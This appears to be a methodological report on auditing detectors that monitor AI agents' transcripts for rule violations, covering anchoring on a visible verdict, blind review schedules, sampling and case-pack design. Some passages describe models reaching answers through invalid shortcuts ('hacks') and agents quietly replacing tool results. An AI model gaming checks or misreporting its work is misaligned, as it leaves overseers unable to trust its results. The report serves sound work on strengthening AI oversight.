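Software developers reviewing code can usually see one another's comments, which may help them. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to each review one of two short pieces of Java code, both of which contained two bugs of the same type and a third of a different type. About half of the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers then counted how many developers found the remaining bugs.

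In the first piece of code, the comment was about a missing check for an empty ("null") input, which reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't. In the second piece, the comment was about an ordinary mistake in the program's logic and made no clear difference. Of the 22 developers who saw it, 10 found the second bug of that type, compared with 8 of the 25 who didn't.

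Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to distract developers from the other type of bug, but found no significant sign of this. In the first piece of code, 14 of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't see it (*p* = 0.28). Across both pieces of code, the rates were 63% with a comment and 71% without. With so few developers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 29-percentage-point drop in the detection rate to an 11-point rise. The experiment therefore gives no reason to hide comments from code reviewers, but it can't rule out a fairly large distraction.

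The study also did not test deference to a wrong verdict, because every comment was correct. The developers' task was only to find further bugs, whereas an auditor who confirms or rejects a flag must decide whether the earlier reviewer was right.

The developers were poor judges of how much the comment influenced them. Of those who saw the comment about the logic mistake and then found the second one, half said the comment had influenced them extremely. Yet developers who hadn't seen the comment found the second mistake nearly as often. Asking auditors afterwards whether the verdict swayed them is therefore a weak check.

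### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

A visible verdict seems to sway auditors more when the evidence is ambiguous. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed marks that either an AI tool or another radiologist had made on mammograms. They rejected 63% of the AI tool's false marks on large calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognise as harmless, compared with 46% on small calcium deposits and 21% on benign masses, which are harder to tell from cancer. The crowdworkers' labels were even more ambiguous, since reasonable people could disagree about many of them.

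These radiologists always saw the first reader's marks, so the study can't show what they would have concluded without them. They corrected 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms and 20 of their 52 misses. They were about twice as likely to correct an error made by the AI tool as one made by a human colleague. This may be because the AI tool's errors were easier to spot rather than because the radiologists distrusted AI, since in half of the readings they didn't know who had made the marks. The odds of a correct final decision were about 1.4 times as high when the researchers revealed the source as when they hid it.

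The effort of checking also matters. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (the GEMINI study) examined live screening in which an AI system flagged 1,345 examinations for an extra review. Senior readers recalled only 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed over half of the flags after looking at earlier mammograms, and about 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading. These readers didn't defer to the system, but they had decisive evidence and could dismiss a flag quickly. For Park and colleagues' students, by contrast, accepting a finished report took no effort, while rewriting it used up some of their 12 minutes.

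Expertise helps mainly against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without AI findings. When the AI findings were false alarms, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

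*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) similarly found that misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage radiology trainees' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation held steady. But experience did not protect Taib and colleagues' readers when the tool missed a cancer. An expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but has to decide to keep searching when there is no mark.

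The effect also depends on whether the verdict only states a conclusion, as a suggested BI-RADS category does, or shows where to look. The null-check comment showed where to look, and it improved the search. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports a similar result from 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at the regions that contained real lesions.

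A team that wants the best decision on each case might therefore show auditors where a suspicious passage is but withhold the score. Even an accurate pointer causes problems when the goal is to measure the detector. If the company's auditors received pointers only in flagged transcripts, they would find a larger share of the real violations there than in unflagged ones, and the estimate of the detector's recall would again be too high.

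## Deciding whether to withhold the verdict, and for how long

Auditors need to judge cases without seeing the detector's verdict if the audit is meant to measure the detector, however good the detector is. When the aim is the best decision on each case, whether to show them the verdict depends on how often it is wrong, how much a wrong verdict lowers their accuracy and how much a right one raises it.

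### Deleting one clause

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured both the harm and the help. Six AI agents handled an order in a simulated supply chain, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods in a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent filed a report, and if it noticed a problem, it could raise an alarm and name the step where it thought the problem began. An LLM auditor, Qwen3-30B, then read the reports and the initial documentation to identify the step where the defect had entered.

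The auditor judged the same episodes (complete runs of the chain) with and without the clause "Suspected origin: step N" in the reports, which were otherwise unchanged. Arslan ran the experiment with two models as the agents and separated the episodes in which some agent had named the true origin from those in which none had.

| Agents' suggestion | Agents' model | Auditor correct with clause | Auditor correct without clause | Change in points (95% interval) | Episodes |
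|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 (+35.3 to +46.9) | 5,864 |
| Wrong | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 (+22.6 to +30.6) | 2,407 |
| Correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 (−25.5 to −4.9) | 3,988 |
| Correct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 (−12.6 to −5.6) | 6,439 |

An accuracy of 4.1% is much worse than the 20% expected from picking one of the five steps at random, or the 31% from always naming the most likely step. When the GPT-4.1 mini agents were wrong, the auditor chose one of their suggested steps 94.4% of the time with the clause and 3.4% of the time without it.

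Arslan's registered hypothesis was that agents told they shared responsibility would raise fewer alarms than agents told they were individually responsible, and that the gap would widen as more companies divided the chain between them. Neither model's results supported it. The clause deletion was exploratory, and so was the division into right and wrong suggestions, which depended on what the agents wrote rather than on random assignment. But the effect held up when Arslan reran both versions in shuffled order to rule out a change in the auditor model between runs. All four estimates came within 2.3 points of the originals.

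Arslan fixed the protocols for two further tests before collecting their data. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 replaced the auditor, with about 200 episodes in each condition. Where the suggestion was wrong, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy by 23.1 points with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 8.5 with the Claude agents. Sonnet 5 gained 39.0 and 30.5 points. Where the suggestion was correct, deleting the clause lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 30.0 points and Sonnet 5's by 17.5 with the GPT-4.1 mini agents, but neither had a clear loss with the Claude agents. A stronger auditor was not necessarily more independent, since GPT-5 reached only 28.1% without the clause on episodes where Qwen3-30B reached about 45%.

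The second test repeated the experiment on a software delivery chain in which a different vendor handled each step. Deleting a wrong suggestion raised accuracy by 47.7 and 61.1 points for the two agent models. Deleting a correct one changed it by −1.7 and +4.0 points, and both intervals included zero. Arslan thinks correct suggestions mattered little because the software records contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the origin unaided.

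The supply-chain results also suggest that better evidence can replace the suggestion. When the auditor read the raw documentation instead of the agents' reports, it found the origin in 60.3% of the episodes where the GPT-4.1 mini agents were wrong and in 76.7% of those where they were right. Both figures are higher than with the reports and the clause. With the Claude agents, the raw documentation gave 69.4% and 69.1%, below the 80.6% that the auditor reached with a correct suggestion. This comparison changed much more than one clause, but the raw documentation is closer to what a blind auditor should receive, because deleting the clause alone still let the auditor see which agents had raised an alarm and what they had written about it.

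Arslan also gave the auditor episodes without a defect, and told it that there might be nothing to find. The auditor made no allegations in the 7,996 episodes where no agent had raised an alarm. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of episodes with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and in 62.6% with the Claude agents. Because none of these episodes had a defect, the absence of allegations doesn't show that the auditor would miss defects that the agents missed. Testing that would require defective episodes in which no agent had raised an alarm. The contrast is still a reason for caution when measuring recall, because the auditor accused a company only after an agent had raised an alarm.

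The audit prompt can itself contain a verdict. An earlier version of Arslan's prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, and the auditor accepted this false premise in 62.3% and 83.3% of the silent, defect-free episodes. A company that tells its auditors "these transcripts were flagged" would make the same mistake.

### The break-even error rate

Arslan combines the gain and the cost of withholding a conclusion in one formula:

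Δ = P(wrong) · Δ|wrong + P(correct) · Δ|correct

Here Δ is the overall change in the auditor's accuracy, P(wrong) and P(correct) are the shares of upstream conclusions that are wrong and correct, and the other two terms are the changes in accuracy in each group. If withholding gains *g* points when the conclusion is wrong and costs *c* points when it is correct, the two effects cancel when the share of wrong conclusions is

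*c* / (*c* + *g*).

The auditor does better without the upstream conclusion when the upstream error rate is above a break-even point. That point is 14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2), or about 26%, for the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 9.0 / (9.0 + 26.7), or about 25%, for the Claude agents.

The same deletion helped one chain and did almost nothing for the other because the agents' actual error rates differed. In the episodes in the table, the GPT-4.1 mini agents were wrong 60% of the time, and deleting the clause raised the auditor's combined accuracy from about 31% to 49%. The Claude agents were wrong 27% of the time, just above the break-even rate, and accuracy went from about 61% to 62%. Arslan's own overall figures (26.0% to 35.5%, and 63.2% to 63.5%) cover a different set of episodes, so they aren't comparable with these.

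That the two chains happen to agree on 25% does not justify adopting it as a general rule. Combining the extreme ends of Arslan's intervals gives break-even rates from 9% to 42% for the first chain and from 15% to 36% for the second. The rate is above 40% when GPT-5 audits the GPT-4.1 mini agents. It is close to zero in the software chain, so withholding would be worthwhile there even with a very good detector.

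The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Among the company's 400 flagged transcripts, a wrong verdict is a false alarm and a correct one is a real violation, so withholding the flag would lead auditors to confirm fewer false alarms but miss more violations. If missing a violation is *w* times as bad as confirming a false alarm, the break-even rate becomes *wc* / (*wc* + *g*). With Arslan's first pair of numbers and *w* = 5, it rises from 26% to 64%. A company with that weighting would show its auditors the flag unless nearly two-thirds of the flags were false.

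Unflagged transcripts need separate treatment. Violations are rare, so the detector's all-clear is nearly always correct and the formula will favour showing it. But auditors read unflagged transcripts to find the few violations the detector missed, and those barely affect an average taken over thousands of harmless transcripts.

To use the formula, a team has to know how often its detector is wrong. Arslan suggests estimating this in advance on representative data, which works only while deployment cases resemble that data. The estimate needs either cases with known answers or blind judgements, so a team without known answers has to withhold the verdict from someone first, even if it plans to show its auditors the verdict later.

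### Showing the auditor all the reasoning

Some designers instead give the auditor everything the first model wrote. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. Each prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that 87% of respondents had chosen a wrong answer, an expert endorsement, the user's opinion or an irrelevant distraction. A second model then read the question, the cue and Qwen's full reasoning and answer, and made the final decision. They hoped that a model from another developer would detect where the cue had misled Qwen.

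Wang and colleagues also had each auditor answer the same questions, with the same cues, without seeing Qwen's work, so each model's blind and informed audits can be compared. The averages below cover all four cues, with 200 questions per cue.

| Auditor | Average, blind | Average, informed | Majority cue, blind | Majority cue, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 88.7% |
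| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% | 87.5% | 40.0% |

Qwen averaged 77.6% without an audit, so three of the five auditors made its answers worse or no better. Only GPT-4o clearly benefited from seeing Qwen's reasoning. Kimi was the best model on its own but the worst informed auditor, so a team can't choose an informed auditor by comparing candidates' solo scores.

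Deference to Qwen doesn't explain why Kimi's accuracy fell to 40.0% on the majority cue. Qwen was right 83.0% of the time, so an auditor that copied it would have scored the same. Kimi must have replaced at least half of Qwen's correct answers with wrong ones. The audit prompt may be partly responsible. It asked which response was better and requested "A or B", which could confuse a model given more than two options. If so, these figures are weaker evidence about the effect of seeing another model's reasoning than they appear to be.

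The headline result comes from choosing the auditor by type of cue, with GLM-5 for the user's opinion and GPT-4o for the other three. On questions not used to make that choice, this method scored 88.4%, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4o throughout and 80.5% for Qwen alone. But it has to know in advance which kind of cue each question contains, and it scored about the same as Kimi did blind (88.6%). That comparison is rough, because the two figures come from overlapping but different sets of questions and have no confidence intervals. Still, it gives a team little reason to build the more complicated pipeline before trying a strong blind auditor.

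Results from longer chains depended on the order of the models. Wang and colleagues passed questions with the majority cue through the same six models in three orders and got 39.0%, 61.5% and 83.5%. The best result was not meaningfully better than Qwen's alone.

### Four schedules

A team can also choose when to show the verdict. The table compares four schedules.

| Schedule | What it can measure | What it costs |
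|---|---|---|
| Never reveal | The detector's precision and recall | Auditors can't use the verdict to catch their own oversights |
| Judge, record, then reveal | Precision and recall, from the first judgements; how often auditors change their minds, and in which direction | Extra time on each case; the final judgements are open to anchoring |
| Separate blind and informed groups | Precision and recall, from the blind group; the size of the anchoring effect, from the difference between the groups | Two judgements per case, or fewer cases in each group |
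| Always reveal | How well the detector and auditor perform together, on cases with known answers | No trustworthy estimate of the detector's accuracy |

The organisers can use the verdict even if they never reveal it to the auditors. Once the auditors have finished, the organisers can compare the two sets of results and send any disagreements to someone else to settle. This is the simplest schedule for a pure measurement audit, where knowing the verdict wouldn't help the auditors anyway.

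### Judging before the reveal

The second schedule comes from forensic science. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed it for DNA analysis, where a crime-scene sample may be degraded or mix several people's DNA. The analyst first interprets the sample without seeing any suspect's profile. This includes recording which genetic variants are present, how many people contributed, how likely the test is to have missed something, and which variants would include or exclude a person. The analyst sees the reference profiles only after this, starting with people whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and ending with the suspects.

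Before seeing the detector's verdict, an auditor of the company's transcripts could likewise record whether the agent broke a rule, which rule, and where in the transcript. Writing down the reasons as well as the answer makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence later without anyone noticing.

Krane and colleagues let analysts revise their first interpretation freely as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits the changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. It could also have examiners state their confidence at the start, then require a colleague's blind review before they change a high-confidence judgement,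 or forbid such changes.

The add-only rule would be a poor choice for an audit. An addition to a fingerprint comparison might be one more feature of the print, but in a transcript audit it would be a violation that the auditor reported only after seeing a flag, which is what anchoring produces. The confidence rule suits audits better, and it fits some evidence about how people use AI advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from an AI system's. The more confident people had been, the less likely they were to adopt the system's answer (odds ratio 0.58). The analysis was exploratory, involved only 27 people, and can't show whether the confident people were right to keep their answers. Still, it suggests that a change from high confidence is unusual enough to be worth checking.

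An expanded version of linear sequential unmasking covers any kind of information. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet on which a laboratory rates each item of information from 1 to 5 for its power to bias, its subjectivity and its irrelevance to the task. Examiners see items with high ratings late or never. The suggested ratings draw on published experiments but still depend on judgement.

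Two of their examples resemble a detector's verdict. The first is another examiner's decision about the same material, which they rate 4 for bias and 5 for irrelevance because a verifier is supposed to reach an independent conclusion. They recommend blind verification. The second is the ranking from a fingerprint database search, which they rate 4 for bias but only 3 for irrelevance, since the examiner may need it for a complete analysis. A colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates, and the examiner compares them before seeing the rankings. The examiner must justify any later change of mind in writing. A detector's score is like the other examiner's decision when the audit is measuring the detector, and like the database ranking when the audit is deciding what to do about a case.

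There is less evidence that these procedures improve decisions than their popularity suggests. In a published reply to Krane and colleagues, Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often such bias affected DNA analysts, so a laboratory that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum added that several of the studies Krane and colleagues cited had tested only students. Krane and colleagues agreed that more research was needed but thought it foolish to assume that DNA analysts were immune. *Biased and Biasing* recounts that the FBI put more emphasis on a linear approach after its examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. But *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a research review, finds it still unclear how crime scene investigators could put the expanded version into practice.

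### What a late reveal protects

Recording a judgement before the reveal protects that judgement, but not the one the auditor makes afterwards. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, showed autopsy photographs from four fatal shootings to 252 people who worked in death investigation. The researchers also gave them a case history and scene photographs, edited to suggest either suicide or homicide. Some participants saw the autopsy photographs first and others the history. Participants gave an opinion after each stage and could not change the first one.

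In one case, 20 participants judged from the autopsy photographs that the death was a homicide, and none called it a suicide. After the same group read a history suggesting suicide, 19 called it a suicide and 2 called it a homicide.

The history seems to have had more influence when participants saw it last. Across the four cases, 68% of final answers were "suicide" when the suicide history came last, compared with 45% when it came first. With the homicide history, 80% of final answers were "homicide" when it came last and 59% when it came first. These percentages leave out the many participants who skipped questions, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. Following the history wasn't necessarily a mistake, since investigators normally need some context to tell suicide from homicide. But a company that uses this schedule should calculate its detector's precision from the first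 judgements only, because using the final ones would lose the benefit of withholding the verdict.

A team with some known answers can use its auditors' second judgements, made after they see the detector's verdict, to check whether revealing the verdict helps. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a benchmark, which is the best performance anyone could get by optimally combining an AI system's recommendation with the predictions people made before seeing it. The team can compare the second judgements with that benchmark, with the auditor alone and with the detector alone. If auditors are less accurate after seeing the verdict than before, the team should stop revealing it.

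The team also has to decide whether to reveal each verdict as soon as the auditor has judged that case or wait until the whole batch is finished. Waiting is safer, because an auditor who sees the detector's verdict after every transcript will soon learn what kinds of behaviour it flags and how often, and can bring those expectations to the next transcript. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the results of similar past cases at 4 out of 5 for biasing power, the same as a colleague's decision. For an LLM auditor, the team can avoid the problem by starting a new session for each case. Human auditors will remember earlier verdicts, so they should see none until they have recorded all their first judgements.

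### Splitting the auditors, or always revealing

Measuring how strongly a verdict influences auditors who see it from the start requires separate blind and informed groups. Counting how many answers change after a late reveal doesn't measure this influence, because auditors who have already recorded an answer may defend it. The comparison is easy with LLM auditors because the same model can judge every case twice in separate sessions, as it did in Arslan's experiment. Human auditors would remember the transcript the second time, so they need to be randomly assigned to two groups.

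Random assignment limits how small an effect the company can detect. Suppose it gives 200 of its 400 flagged transcripts to blind auditors and 200 to informed ones, and each group confirms about 70%. The difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The test would reveal a shift of 16 to 20 points, like the one the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 implied, but could easily miss a shift of 5. Having both groups judge all 400 would give a more precise answer but double the work.

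Always revealing the verdict makes sense when the aim is good decisions, the detector's error rate is known to be well below the break-even rate, and a test has shown that the auditor does better with the verdict than without it.

Even then, the company should withhold the verdict on a random sample of cases. Its agents will change, and so will the ways they break the rules, so a detector that was wrong on 10% of its flags in spring may be wrong on 40% by autumn. Auditors who see the verdict could still confirm most of those flags.

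## Choosing the cases and preparing the case pack

A case pack can reveal the detector's verdicts even after the organisers have deleted every flag from it. If the company gave its auditors only the 400 flagged transcripts, they would soon notice that nearly all of them contained something suspicious, and would know the verdict on each new transcript before opening it. An LLM auditor that judges each transcript in a separate session can't notice this pattern, but it will still learn the verdict if its prompt mentions where the cases came from.

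The company also couldn't measure recall with such a pack, because any violations the detector missed are among the 9,600 unflagged transcripts. Asking auditors to report anything else they notice doesn't solve this. According to *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on checking LLM judges in biomedical research, errors that reviewers add to a detector's findings count as misses only if the reviewers made a documented and sufficiently complete search for misses. An auditor who happens to spot a second violation while checking a flag hasn't made such a search.

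### How many cases of each kind

Drawing 400 transcripts at random from all 10,000 would avoid both problems, but only about 16 would be flagged, which is too few to estimate precision. Stratified sampling by verdict instead draws separate random samples from flagged and unflagged cases. Suppose the company draws 200 of its 400 flagged transcripts and the auditors confirm 140. The 95% interval for the detector's precision then runs from about 63% to 76%, which is narrow enough for most purposes.

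The unflagged sample is harder to size because violations are rare there. The table compares samples of 200 and 1,000 unflagged transcripts, assuming that 1% of unflagged transcripts contain a violation, that the auditors find exactly the expected number in each sample, and that 280 of the 400 flags are correct.

| | 200 unflagged | 1,000 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the auditors expect to find | 2 | 10 |
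| Chance of drawing none | 13% | Below 0.01% |
| 95% interval for the violation rate | 0.1–3.6% | 0.5–1.8% |
| Missed violations among all 9,600 | About 12 to 340 | About 46 to 176 |
| Detector's recall | 45–96% | 61–86% |

With 200 unflagged transcripts, the company couldn't tell whether its detector misses half of all violations or almost none. With 1,000, it would have a usable but still imprecise estimate. But its auditors would have to read 1,200 transcripts rather than 400, which at ten minutes each would take 200 hours instead of 67.

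The larger sample also reduces the effect of a single wrong judgement. In a sample of 200 unflagged transcripts, each represents 48 in the full set, so one false alarm adds 48 violations to the estimate. With 1,000 transcripts, it adds about 10. But a larger sample doesn't help if auditors are consistently too strict. If they wrongly marked 1% of the harmless transcripts as violations, they would roughly double the estimated number of missed violations at either sample size.

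Standard sample-size formulas can mislead here. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) tested a tool that finds poor coding practices and used such a formula to decide to label 381 files. The formula guarantees a margin of error of 5 percentage points even for a proportion of 50%. That margin is reasonable for estimating precision but useless for estimating a violation rate of around 1%.

Some detectors give more than two verdicts. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes an audit of an LLM judge that had labelled search and recommendation results as irrelevant, partial or relevant. The organisers first fixed a list of 48,876 records, excluding any used in pilot tests, and then drew 90 labelled irrelevant, 120 partial and 90 relevant. This overrepresented the two rarer labels, so they weighted the results to match the label proportions in the full list.

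A company whose detector gives a score could similarly divide the unflagged transcripts into near misses and clear passes, and sample the near misses more heavily. That saves work only if the near misses contain more violations, which isn't guaranteed. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether published papers matched predicted research ideas. In an early check, an expert found matches in 3 of the judge's 25 borderline rejections and 3 of its 15 clear rejections. The samples are small, but the result is a reason to keep some clear passes in the pack.

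The mix of cases can change how people judge them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though the increase could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that the second session was a study, so the mix may not explain the whole difference.

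In the running example, violations would make up about 36% of the pack with 200 unflagged transcripts, 13% of the pack with 1,000, and under 4% of the full set. A higher share of violations may help human auditors catch them, but it may also lead to more false alarms, which do the most harm among the unflagged transcripts. The company should at least keep the mix the same if it wants to compare one audit with the next.

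### What to remove

| Item | How it reveals the verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, score and category | They are the verdict | Leave them out, and put the full list of rules on the answer form |
| Written rationale | It argues for the verdict | Leave it out |
| Highlighted passages | They show where the detector found a problem | Keep the passage and remove the highlighting |
| File and folder names | A name such as "flagged_0412" states the verdict | Use random identifiers |
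| Order | Detectors often list cases by score | Shuffle flagged and unflagged cases together |
| Batch | Separate exports can differ in date or format | Export all cases together with the same script |
| Number of flagged cases | Auditors can guess from it, or aim for a matching total | Leave it out of all instructions and messages |

Building the case pack from the original transcripts, copying only what auditors need, is safer than trying to delete everything from the detector's output that might reveal its verdict. Deletion also tends to leave gaps. For example, if flagged transcripts have an empty "reason" box and the others have no box, auditors can tell which transcripts were flagged.

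A detector that ran while the agent was working may have left traces in the evidence, such as a message that it had blocked the agent's next step. The organisers can end the transcript just before that message. They should then cut some unflagged transcripts short too, so that auditors can't tell from an abrupt ending that a case was flagged.

Identifiers should be random codes, with the key in a separate file. Hashes of the original file names are unsuitable because anyone who has those names can recompute them. Shuffling the transcripts separately for each auditor also means that tired auditors won't all reach the same ones last.

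Evans and colleagues had to disguise their inserted mammograms well enough to fool working radiologists. They put fictitious names, dates of birth and reference numbers in the file headers, but kept each patient's real year of birth because age matters when reading a mammogram. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The company could replace customers' names in its transcripts but would have to keep the agent's permissions.

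The organisers should also consider removing details of who produced the work. In the experiments on vulnerable code, Shahriar and colleagues also varied the supposed programmer. Llama 3.3's detection rate for vulnerable functions was 46 percentage points higher when the prompt named a first-time contributor with a rejected patch than when it named a prolific long-time contributor, but its false positive rate was also 45 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked unaffected on average by whether the prompt named a junior developer or a senior security engineer, but it flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the junior developer had supposedly written them, and 15 others only when the senior engineer had.

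Auditors may also know the detector well enough to guess its verdicts. The annotators in *LLM Code Smells* had no prior knowledge of the tool they were helping to test. The company could likewise choose auditors who did not build its detector. Once the pack is ready, someone should test whether auditors could still guess the verdicts from it.

### Writing the instructions

Arslan's auditor accepted a false statement that a defect existed, so the instructions must not imply that anything is wrong with a case. The choice of verb also affects how much a model flags. Shahriar and colleagues asked models either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of them. All eight models flagged more code under the second wording. On average, they found 20 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 18 points more of the harmless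 ones.

Remarks about the stakes can have a similar effect. When the prompt mentioned that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays, the share of vulnerable functions the models found was on average 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt, which asked only whether the code was safe or vulnerable. A warning about security breaches made almost no difference on average.

The company's instructions could read: "Decide whether the agent broke any of the attached rules. Answer yes, no, or can't tell from the evidence." The company could also state that the cases were chosen for several reasons, so that human auditors don't try to work out what the cases have in common.

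Neutral instructions still need precise definitions. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) studied AI agents that solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. One detector flagged "quiet replacements", in which an agent used the right value without rerunning the calculation or saying that the calculator was wrong. One blind annotator also counted eight events as quiet replacements even though the agent had rerun the calculation. The detector's estimated recall was 50% if those events counted as misses and 83% if they didn't. The company should therefore give its auditors the same rules and definitions as its detector, but no examples the detector has labelled in the current set.

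### Three published designs

In three studies, auditors judged cases without seeing an automatic verdict. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models reach the right answer to a science problem through an invalid shortcut, or "hack". *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that detects when a model has got stuck repeating itself. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) compared five tools that look for vulnerabilities, and tested the LLM judge that decided whether each reported finding matched a known vulnerability.

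| Study | Auditors | What they saw | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 21 PhD experts, one per solution | Solutions and written guidelines | 107 flagged and 193 unflagged solutions, shuffled |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | Human reviewers, and separately GPT-5.6 Sol | Generated text and definitions | 41 flagged and 40 unflagged outputs |
| Liu and Böhme | Two PhD students in security | Findings without the judge's decisions | 50 findings drawn at random |

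Ren and colleagues tried to draw equal numbers of flagged and unflagged solutions for each of three models in each of three subjects. Where flagged solutions ran out, they added unflagged ones. The experts confirmed 63% of the first detector's flags and found hacks in 21% of the solutions it had passed. If the sampling within each group was random, both rates also apply to the larger collection, so the researchers could use them to correct their estimates of how common hacks were. In chemistry, for example, the estimate for the three models rose from about 21% to 38%.

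The researchers then built a better detector, a majority vote of three models. It caught 61% of the hacks that the experts had confirmed (63 of 103) and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Its recall on the whole collection is probably lower than 61%, because the sample deliberately overrepresented flagged solutions and a hack that one detector catches is probably easier for another to catch. The difference can be large. The first detector caught 63% of the hacks in the sample, but if it flagged a fifth of the whole collection, its recall there would be only about 43%.

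The researchers also used 180 of the 300 solutions to develop the new detector, which could have inflated its agreement with the experts. It apparently didn't, since the detector agreed with them on 75.7% of those 180 solutions and 75.0% of the other 120. Each solution had only one expert, so we don't know how often two experts would have disagreed.

The experts caught things that a less careful auditor would have missed. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The first detector accepted the claim, but the expert factored the number as 23² × 1867.

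Lazaridis and colleagues measured the detector's precision at 88% and its recall at 82%, and they note that these figures describe only their 81 outputs. Their sample was more useful for learning what kinds of mistakes the detector made. They included unflagged outputs that had run to the maximum length, a plausible place to find missed loops. All eight of the detector's misses were long repeated blocks that its rules didn't cover. The company could similarly oversample unflagged transcripts in which an agent deleted files.

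The human reviewers initially agreed on 69 of the 81 outputs, and a third judgement, also made without the detector's results, settled the other 12. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the same texts without seeing any earlier labels and agreed with the final human labels on 75. However, it agreed with the detector more often than the human reviewers did, and if it had been the only auditor, the detector's measured recall would have been 93% instead of 82%.

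Liu and Böhme drew their 50 findings at random from everything the five tools had reported, without stratifying by the judge's decision. The two students agreed with each other on every finding and with the judge on 48. The unweighted agreement rate is therefore a fair estimate of how often the judge is right about a reported finding. But most findings matched nothing. The tools reported 912 findings and made 122 successful detections. If each detection came from one matching finding, a random sample of 50 would contain about seven matches, and a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students on about 43.

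Both of the judge's errors were matches it wrongly rejected. Two errors in roughly 43 rejections could mean anywhere from a handful to more than 100 wrong rejections among all the findings. Liu and Böhme checked every accepted finding by hand and found one mistake, but they only sampled the rejected ones. The students saw only reported findings, so they could not have discovered a vulnerability that all five tools missed. The researchers measured the tools' recall separately, using 50 known vulnerabilities.

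### Displaying the label for correction

Many review tools show the automatic label beside each case and ask the reviewer to correct it if it is wrong. Adeniji and colleagues tried this quick method before their blind study. One of them reviewed 90 of 180 agent runs in a viewer that showed the automatic labels and let the reviewer override them. For 67 of the 90 runs, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The researchers acknowledge that this "favors agreement". The reviewer had also chosen which runs to review.

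Two annotators later read 40 randomly chosen runs as plain text and judged them without using the viewer or seeing the automatic labels. The table shows how often they agreed with those labels.

| Question | Labels displayed | Blind annotator 1 | Blind annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover from a wrong tool result? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
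| Did the agent check the result? | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

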